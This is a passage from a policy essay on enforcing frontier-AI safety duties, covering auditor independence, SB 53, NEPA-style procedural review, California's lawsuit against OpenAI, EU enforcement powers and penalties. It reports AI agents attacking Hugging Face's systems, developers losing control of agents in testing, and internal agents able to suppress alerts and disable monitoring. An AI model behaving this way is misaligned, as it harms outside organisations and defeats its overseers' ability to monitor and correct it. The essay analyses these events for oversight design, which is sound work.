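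They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accountants of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they have an interest in the growth of this market. This doesn't justify dismissing the scheme, but it is a reason to leave the final say on standards to the government, as the co-authors themselves suggest.

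### Illinois and California

Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. These suit things that change slowly, such as security and company decision-making, better than they suit individual models. OpenAI had METR test GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and released its successor, Astra, in September, so an auditor who came every January would have examined both models after OpenAI had made its decisions about them. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with reviews triggered by new releases or serious incidents.

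California has started with the auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. A summary by a law firm, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, describes two tiers:

- **Registration (AB 1405).** From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
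- **Credentials (SB 813).** Auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations, a voluntary status that the state grants.

AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from evaluating their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* reports that auditors also can't take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing its system.

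Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although an audit may reduce its legal liability. A company that accepts the legal risk can still "grade its own homework," which Bauer-Kahan said the industry can't be left to do, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A company that does want an audit can look for a lenient registered auditor.

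The quality of these audits will depend on standards that the state has not yet written. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before SB 813 passed, described a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceed it. A company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an audit against the minimum standard, even if that standard required little more than the documents published under SB 53. Newsom later ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

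In November 2026, Newsom's panel recommended that the state make independent testing compulsory, license the verification organisations, and be able to revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised the panel's call for mandatory embedded evaluators. An evaluator inside the company is much more likely to hear of an abandoned test, but may also grow close to the people she checks.

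Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, noted in the same collection of reactions that the panel left the legislature to decide who pays and selects the verifiers. He found this encouraging. But a licence shows only that an auditor was competent and independent when the state granted it, while payment and selection affect every audit afterwards.

Another approach is to let auditors compete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opt in would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse. Competition might produce cheaper and better methods, since nobody yet knows the best way to check a frontier developer, but certifiers might also compete by asking less of developers. Ball includes safeguards against this race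 to the bottom. They would have to work well, because even a lenient certificate would prevent victims of such misuse from suing the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

Milad Pira, an academic whom KERO interviewed about the California laws, argued that independence depends on whether auditors can tell the truth without consequences, not on who pays them. The best-known experiment on the question suggests that auditors' freedom to tell the truth is closely connected to who pays them.

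In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to submit pollution reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

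Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that made their clients appear to comply.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it broke the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

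The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A state that copied only the random assignment shouldn't expect the full effect.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

The conflict of interest may be worse in AI than it was in Gujarat. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that there were five to ten frontier developers in the United States. An evaluator that divided its work equally among five of them would lose a fifth of that work if it offended one, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could look for another client among hundreds of plants. This strengthens the case for paying evaluators from a central fund.

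Random assignment is harder to copy. It requires several qualified auditors for each job, and few people can test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Frequent changes would also waste time, because a new auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. The state could instead appoint an auditor for a fixed term of perhaps two years and bar the company from dismissing or reappointing it.

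A central fund wouldn't remove the pressure that Saurous described, because evaluators would still depend on the company for access. In Gujarat, an inspector could measure a chimney's smoke without much help, but an AI evaluator needs accounts, computing power and an unrestricted version of the model from the company, which can comply slowly with every request. The law would therefore have to guarantee access, with deadlines and a penalty for delay.

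Regulators can repeat measurements to deter auditors from falsifying AI test results. Suppose an auditor falsifies 5 of 40 results. A regulator that repeats 4 tests at random has about a 43% chance of picking at least one of the false ones, or about 69% if it repeats 8. Either chance would probably deter an auditor that could lose its licence. But a model's results vary from run to run, so the regulator needs the exact model version, the settings and enough runs to distinguish cheating from random variation. It can get these only if the company has kept the full record.

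The regulator can repeat a test more easily than it can check a judgement. In Gujarat there was a true amount of pollution to compare with the auditor's figure, but there was no such figure for deciding which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was right. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence about false or missing results than about disagreements over what the results imply.

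Gujarat's plants also faced legal limits on pollution, and those that exceeded the limits risked penalties if a report was honest. The process duties in California and New York mostly set no such limit, so more honest audits there would improve the record but might not change the decision.

California could test some of this before the design is perfect by paying auditors from a levy on large developers, guaranteeing the auditors access, and repeating a random sample of their tests. The panel instead suggested a surcharge on the fees that companies pay their auditors, which would help fund a public computing service. That assumes companies will keep paying their own auditors, and it would make every extra week of auditing more expensive. A levy tied to a developer's spending on AI research would raise money without giving the developer a reason to cut back on auditing.

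## Can a regulator or court enforce the duty by reviewing procedure?

A regulator or court can enforce much of a process duty without deciding whether a model is safe, provided it can see the developer's internal records. It can easily check that a report exists and appeared on time. It needs documents or witnesses to check whether the report is true, and some technical knowledge of its own to judge whether the developer's reasoning supports the release. American courts have reviewed environmental assessments in roughly this way since the 1970s. They send an assessment back to the agency if its reasoning is careless, but they let the agency go ahead with a harmful project if it has properly considered the harm.

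### Six questions, from easiest to hardest

Suppose a developer, Calder, releases a model called Wren on June 1. The law requires a model report by the day of release, with a summary of the risk assessment and of any outside involvement. It also requires Calder to follow its own safety framework. Calder promised in that framework that ten outside biologists would each test every new model for 20 hours. It also promised not to release a model that gave them "substantial help" towards making a dangerous virus unless a filter blocked such requests, and Wren has no filter.

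1. Is there a document? Calder has put a report on its website, and a clerk could confirm this in a minute.
2. Was it on time? The report appeared on June 1, but some paying customers had been using a preview of Wren since May 20. If the preview counts as a release, the report was 12 days late.
3. Is it complete? Under "outside involvement", Calder wrote only: "Outside biologists tested the model, and most found that it gave no substantial help." Every required heading has some text under it, but the reviewer has to decide whether one sentence is a summary.
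4. Is it true? According to Calder's internal records, only six of the ten biologists finished. Four found no substantial help and two found that there was some. "Most" is therefore accurate, but readers would think the test was better than it was.
5. Did the company follow its own framework? Calder promised ten biologists and used six, which is a plain breach. It is much less clear whether Calder broke its promise about substantial help, since that depends on what "substantial" means and whose opinion counts.
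6. Does the reasoning support the decision? Calder's head of safety dismissed the two critics because everything Wren told them was in textbooks. But they had also written that Wren found mistakes in their laboratory procedure, which a textbook can't do.

Partway through the fifth question, the reviewer moves from reviewing procedure to reviewing substance. Anyone can count the biologists without expertise, but deciding whether Wren's help was substantial means judging the model.

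The narrow version of the sixth question is whether the head of safety answered her critics' main point. This is close to a procedural question, and a reviewer can see that the file contains no answer. The broad version is whether she was right, which only someone who knows biology can judge. A regulator that reviews only the narrow version can make Calder reconsider, but Calder could then write a decent answer and release Wren anyway.

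The developer writes the framework, so it has a lot of influence over how much of it a regulator can enforce. A regulator can enforce "ten biologists for 20 hours each" but can do very little with "appropriate expert testing", so a cautious legal department will prefer the second. Regulators could require numbers wherever they make sense.

SB 53 gives the fourth question legal force by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Calder would certainly invoke that exemption.

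### The "hard look" in environmental law

The best-developed legal model for this kind of review is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970. Before a US federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a mine, it must write a detailed statement of the effects. The agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. Opponents can sue over a poor statement, and judges then ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences.

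In a hard look, the judge reads the agency's file without running a new study. She asks whether the agency overlooked an important problem, ignored contrary evidence or gave an explanation that doesn't fit the facts. The Supreme Court applied the same general standard outside environmental law in a 1983 case on car safety. The government had dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected nearly all manufacturers to choose belts that drivers could easily detach. The court set the decision aside because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags, but it didn't decide that airbags were worth the money. Calder's head of safety made a similar mistake when she didn't answer her critics' main point.

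*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) established that NEPA demands little beyond this. In the Supreme Court's words, the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The US Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort in Washington State, which opponents feared would harm a large herd of mule deer. A lower court wanted a finished plan for protecting the deer and a worst-case analysis, but the Supreme Court held that NEPA required neither. The Service had to discuss possible protections but didn't have to adopt any, and it could lawfully have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

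In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to be even more deferential. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after writing a statement of more than 3,600 pages about its effects. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board hadn't fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority wrote that judges should accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its statement within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed statement is not enough reason to cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

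Under the reasoning in *Robertson*, a developer that recorded a serious danger, discussed it honestly and released the model would have complied. Under *Seven County*, it could also leave out some indirect dangers if it had a sensible reason for excluding them. A legislature that borrowed the hard look would make the sixth question enforceable only in the narrow sense.

### What the reviews cost

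NEPA reviews have become slow and long. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the process, examined 1,276 full environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. They took 4.5 years on average, and half took more than 3.5 years. In a related count, the average final statement was 661 pages. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy paid contractors an average of $6.6 million per statement. The median was $1.4 million, so a few expensive reviews account for much of the total.

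Lawsuits add to the delay. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permits, studied appeals that courts decided between 2013 and 2022. The appeals ended on average about 4.2 years after the agency finished its review, and the agencies won roughly 80% of them.

NEPA doesn't account for all of this time, because agencies often wait for funding, other permits or a changed design while a review is open. Fewer than one in a hundred federal decisions covered by the law need a full statement. In 2023, Congress limited most full statements to two years and 150 pages.

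But even two years is far too long for a frontier model. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol within months, so a court that took a year to review Sol's assessment file would be ruling on an outdated model. Courts can therefore punish a bad process and improve the next one, but they will rarely change the decision under review. A regulator that wants to affect a particular release has to read the file before the release, within days or weeks.

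Agencies also write long statements partly to protect themselves in court, which the majority in *Seven County* complained about. Developers would have the same incentive. A page limit might help, as might a rule letting a reviewer ignore anything the developer doesn't rely on in its reasons for release.

### An agency is not a company

NEPA binds federal agencies, not private companies, which is a serious weakness in the comparison with AI developers. An agency's approval has legal force, so a judge can cancel it and the project has to wait. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model in California, so a judge would have to order the company to stop, which is a much bigger step than canceling an approval.

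Judges also defer to agencies because Congress gave them the decision. Nobody gave developers the task of weighing the public's safety against their own revenue, so a reviewer has less reason to defer to a developer on the sixth question than a court has to defer to the Forest Service.

The two systems also differ in who can sue. Almost any group whose members a project would affect can challenge a NEPA statement, which explains both the thorough enforcement and the delays. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can bring a case. This protects developers from many lawsuits, but it makes enforcement depend on the priorities and budget of one office.

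Courts sometimes review a private company's procedure. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, and the court thought this could amount to bad faith. But directors owe this duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, and Delaware judges require fairly little of a monitoring system once it exists.

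A licensing requirement would close much of the gap. If Congress passed a law like the MONITOR Act, an agency would decide whether to approve a model, and courts could review that decision much as they review a permit for a ski resort.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One of the first public disputes under SB 53 was about the fifth question. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the release lacked the protections against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

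In its defence, OpenAI called the relevant passage of its framework "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. OpenAI said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think the model had that ability, but acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for it and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

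A public document existed, and the complaint looked procedural, but a court might have to rule on substance to decide it. The court would first have to choose between two readings of a text that OpenAI wrote. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself couldn't measure directly.

A court could avoid the second step by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy. The rule would encourage clear drafting, and a company that found its own wording ambiguous could fix it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

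The same problem returned in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that on a plain reading they had. But he conceded that the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer the question at the time.

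It is also uncertain which promises California can enforce. In February, Nolan described the commitments in dispute as legally binding under SB 53, but her July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between those dates, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. If a developer puts its most demanding promises in a voluntary document and its vaguest in the legal one, the state has little to enforce.

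The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already argued that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis.

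### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not for breaking SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) and CBS News both report these two grounds. The Unfair Competition Law is a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint asks the court to apply it to OpenAI's testing.

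The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. But the main allegations concern misleading statements about safety and agents' access to other organisations' systems, rather than a missing report or a violated framework. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

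SB 53's narrow definitions probably explain part of this choice, because the state had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident. The older laws also offer remedies that suit the problem better. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

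The claim about misleading statements is the fourth question in another form. The nuisance claim requires the hardest kind of review. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so the court would have to weigh the two itself. It would also have to decide how secure a test environment should be, without a statutory standard. A process duty that covered containment would have made the case easier, because the state could have compared OpenAI's precautions with a written list.

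The case also shows how much a reviewer depends on documents. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports the state's claim that it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

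OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out over a problem that every major laboratory has. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

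Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. So far, a prosecutor with a subpoena has done much of the checking, after the harm had occurred. An inspector with a standing right to see the test logs could have asked the same questions before July. Employees can also help, since SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting serious dangers. California's expert panel recommended extending that protection to former employees, according to CalMatters.

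### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has much stronger tools. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

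The Commission can answer the first four questions and the countable part of the fifth by demanding documents. An evaluation under Article 92 goes beyond procedural review, because officials would test the model themselves rather than read about someone else's test. The Commission can ask for further safeguards only if such an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. So it can order a company to complete an incomplete file, but it needs its own evidence of danger to tell the company to make the model safer.

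The Commission can fine a provider just for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. It doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the assessment was poor. A thin reply of the kind Bonta describes is therefore much riskier in the EU than in California.

The Act also allows the Commission to negotiate with providers. Before it asks for measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the code of practice. Negotiation could fix problems faster than a lawsuit, but it could also go on for months while the model stays on the market, unless officials set a deadline.

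### When a company rewrites its framework

If a law enforces a company's own promises, the company can respond by changing them. Developers revise their frameworks often. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped pre-release assessments of its models' ability to persuade and manipulate, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In August 2026, it announced another rewrite, saying that a document written mostly in December 2023 no longer fits the systems it is building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

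Anthropic made a more controversial change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties in California, so it may have weakened its best-known safety promise without changing anything the state could enforce.

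Developers should still be able to revise their frameworks. OpenAI had good reason to revise rules that predated its most capable agents, and companies would make very few promises if they could never withdraw them. A good rule would let a developer tighten its framework immediately but make it wait, perhaps 60 days, before a weaker version took effect. The version in force when a training run started could also govern that model until release. Either rule would stop a company from relaxing a threshold in the week its model crossed it, which SB 53 currently allows.

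It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a framework. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, but it also added published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. If a rule had delayed only weaker versions, Anthropic could have argued that the new package was stronger and should take effect at once. A regulator would do better to compare each commitment separately, so that the new reports could start immediately while the old pledge stayed in force for the waiting period. A determined company could still lower its standards after any waiting period, unless the state set a minimum.

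### Written dangers become evidence

A frank risk assessment helps the people who later sue the company. In his complaint, Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer who reads that complaint may well advise a company to put less in its risk assessments.

The law gives companies little protection for such records. Some American courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which keeps a company's honest review of its own mistakes out of a lawsuit, but many have refused. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured sailor. It reasoned that companies have plenty of incentives to carry out such reviews even without the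 privilege. SB 53 exempts the summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests, but a judge can still order a company to produce its files.

When the assessment is voluntary, the easiest course for a company is to put nothing in writing. It can also have its lawyers run the assessment and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice. A law requiring a written record removes the first option, and it could remove the second by stating that the required record is never privileged. This is one of the better arguments for a process duty over voluntary reporting.

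The penalty has to be large enough to deter omissions, though. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a frank paragraph in its assessment will add $50 million to a court judgement. Leaving it out saves the developer an expected $5 million, five times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

Legislators could also give the records partial protection in court by barring plaintiffs from using an assessment to show that a company knew about a danger, if the company fixed the danger within a set time. This would reward developers that act on what they find. But it would take evidence away from victims, and the parties would argue about whether the fix was good enough. A complete privilege would go much too far, since it would protect a company that recorded a danger and did nothing.

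A developer that tested carefully and documented the reasons for its decision can also use that record to show a jury that it took reasonable care. Without a record, it would have to rely on its employees' memories.

### Can the state compel the speech?

In the United States, a duty to write and publish a report may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is the most worrying precedent for process duties. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to write a plan to reduce that risk. The federal appeals court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional, even though companies had to show the assessments only to the state. It reasoned that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a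 contested subject and to act as its censors.

A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against another California law, which made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Frontier AI laws are easier to defend in some respects. The children's law was mainly about what people could read and see, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Courts also apply a much more lenient test when the state requires businesses to disclose facts that nobody seriously disputes. In *NetChoice*, the court contrasted the assessments required by the children's law with a duty to report purely factual information about privacy requests.

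But a model report contains both facts and opinions. It might report that the model solved 9 of 50 tasks, which is a fact, and then conclude that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which is an opinion on a subject where experts disagree strongly. A court might uphold a duty to disclose the tests and strike down a duty to publish the judgement. Legislators could put the two duties in separate provisions, so that the first would stay in force if a court struck down the second. SB 53 is also less vulnerable to challenge because it lets each developer describe its own approach and doesn't tell it what to conclude.

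A pending case will test requirements to disclose facts. In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)) and argued that it compels speech (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). A trial judge refused to block the law. In July 2026, Attorney General Bonta asked the appeals court to uphold that refusal, arguing that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" that helps customers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

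That argument is weaker for a report on catastrophic risk. Few customers choose a chatbot based on how well it resists helping with a biological weapon, so the state would have to rely more on public safety. Further legal challenges are likely in any case. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI law.

### Fines and orders

SB 53's penalties are small for the companies it covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

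| Developer's yearly revenue | SB 53 maximum, one violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | €15 million (3%) |
| 20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | €600 million (3%) |

Suppose that finishing a test would delay a launch by a month and cost the larger developer $50 million, and that the state has a one in five chance of catching the developer if it skips the test. In California, the expected fine for one violation would be $0.2 million, so the developer would lose money by skipping the test only if the state could prove more than 250 separate violations. In the EU, the maximum fine multiplied by the chance of being caught would be €120 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

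The number of violations can matter more than the penalty for each. The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of only $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that OpenAI reported as one violation, and penalized both named defendants for each, the total would be $400,000. But California courts sometimes count every misleading message to the public as a violation, which led to a penalty of about $302 million in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a skipped test is one violation or one for every day the model stays on the market. A short amendment could settle this.

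An order can work better than a fine because a month's delay costs a large developer more than a small one, so the legislature doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be. An order can also get the defect fixed, whereas a company that pays a fine may still have an untested model. The right remedy depends on which of the six questions the developer failed.

| What the reviewer finds | Suitable remedy |
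|---|---|
| No report, or a late one | A daily fine until the company publishes it |
| Missing sections | An order to supply them by a fixed date |
| A false or misleading statement | A large fine and a public correction |
| A skipped step in the framework | An order to carry it out, with the release on hold or restricted until then |
| No answer to a serious objection | An order to reconsider and give written reasons |
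| A complete file for a dangerous model | None under a pure process duty |

These orders can achieve less after a model is released. A regulator can hold back an unreleased model at fairly low risk to the public. It can also restrict a released model that runs on the company's own computers, although this will harm customers who depend on it. If the company has let people download the model, an order to redo the assessment will improve the documentation but can't retrieve the downloaded copies.

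An order to delay a release is also too severe for a trivial mistake. The rule in *Seven County* helps identify such mistakes because it depends on whether a better process might have led to a different decision. Calder's report may have been 12 days late, but an earlier report would have described the same model and the same test, so a fine is enough. The four missing biologists, however, might have changed the decision. If all four had found that Wren gave substantial help, six of the ten would have disagreed with the company's conclusion, so a regulator would have good reason to restrict Wren until the four had finished.

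## Do documented assessments change what organisations do?

Documented assessments sometimes change what organisations do, usually by a modest amount. American factories required to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals cut their releases more than other factories did, and a rule requiring juice producers to analyse their hazards prevented several hundred illnesses a year. Other requirements of this kind have changed little except the paperwork. The clearest successes come from fields where people could measure the harm soon afterwards, which is very hard to do for the worst dangers of frontier AI.

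### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws like the Massachusetts one, which required a plan but no action on it. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether this planning made a difference, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Because most states had no such law, she could compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. The plants that had to plan reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

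Coglianese and Nash reported an early estimate that plants subject to the planning duty cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. In later surveys of this research, Coglianese describes the effect as a roughly 30% reduction, detectable for only about six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements by then, in which case they would have kept their earlier reductions. Planning may also have become routine, or plants in other states may have caught up. How long a planning duty remains useful depends on which explanation is right, and the fading alone doesn't show that.

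*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that state programmes had a smaller effect, cutting pollution by about 12%. The cut was 24% in states that acted early and 5% in those that acted late. The early states may have had more easy improvements to make, or they may have cared more about pollution and supervised their plants better.

A plan can reduce pollution only if it leads to a project that works. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* compared releases of each chemical a project targeted with releases of other chemicals at the same plant, and of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of its target by 9–16% in the first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. A plant could put either in its plan, so a regulator that only counts planned projects would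 miss the difference.

Reporting thresholds can also distort the data, because plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant that uses 10,100 pounds releases 2,000 of them. If it cuts its use by 2%, its reported releases fall from 2,000 pounds to zero, even though its real releases have hardly changed. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, estimated that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The distortion in Bennear's comparison is probably smaller, because plants elsewhere faced similar federal thresholds, but part of the reported improvement may still not have been real.

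### Hazard plans for juice

In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice producers to plan for hazards in much the same way as meat plants. Minor and Parrett (2017) studied the effect in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, using national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Their difference-in-differences method compared the change in juice-related illness with the change over the same period where the rule didn't apply. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

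Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* reports that the FDA had expected the rule to cost producers $44–58 million in the first year and $23 million a year after that. At $23 million a year, preventing one illness costs roughly $45,000 to $50,000. That is high for a mild stomach illness, but not for the kidney failure that contaminated apple juice has caused in children.

The Mercatus Center gives the credit to pasteurisation rather than hazard planning. It has a point, because the rule also required producers to treat juice to kill 99.999% of the most resistant germ of concern. The study is therefore evidence for combining process and outcome rules, and it can't show what planning would have achieved without the outcome rule. Coglianese and Crum cite both this study and Bennear's to support their approach to AI, but warn that positive results are "never guaranteed".

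### Better records and as many accidents

Many companies have adopted environmental management systems, which are internal routines for setting goals, training staff and auditing progress. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a study of British sites with these systems. The sites kept better records and trained workers better than similar sites, but had as many accidents and enforcement actions. Car assembly plants with these systems released as much toxic waste as those without.

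Most of the other studies reviewed find that companies with such systems pollute less. But many of these companies adopted the systems voluntarily, and managers who volunteer for extra audits may well have cut pollution anyway. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, introduced its system after the government sued it over illegal emissions, so the lawsuit could have led to both the system and the improvement.

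A programme can also be wrongly credited with improvements that came before it. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a federal programme that began in 1998, and they could show large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements had happened before the programme existed. Comparing frontier developers before and after a new law could easily lead to the same mistake.

### New York City's missing audits

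New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The law does not require the employer to stop using the tool, however bad the results are.

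For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audits, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

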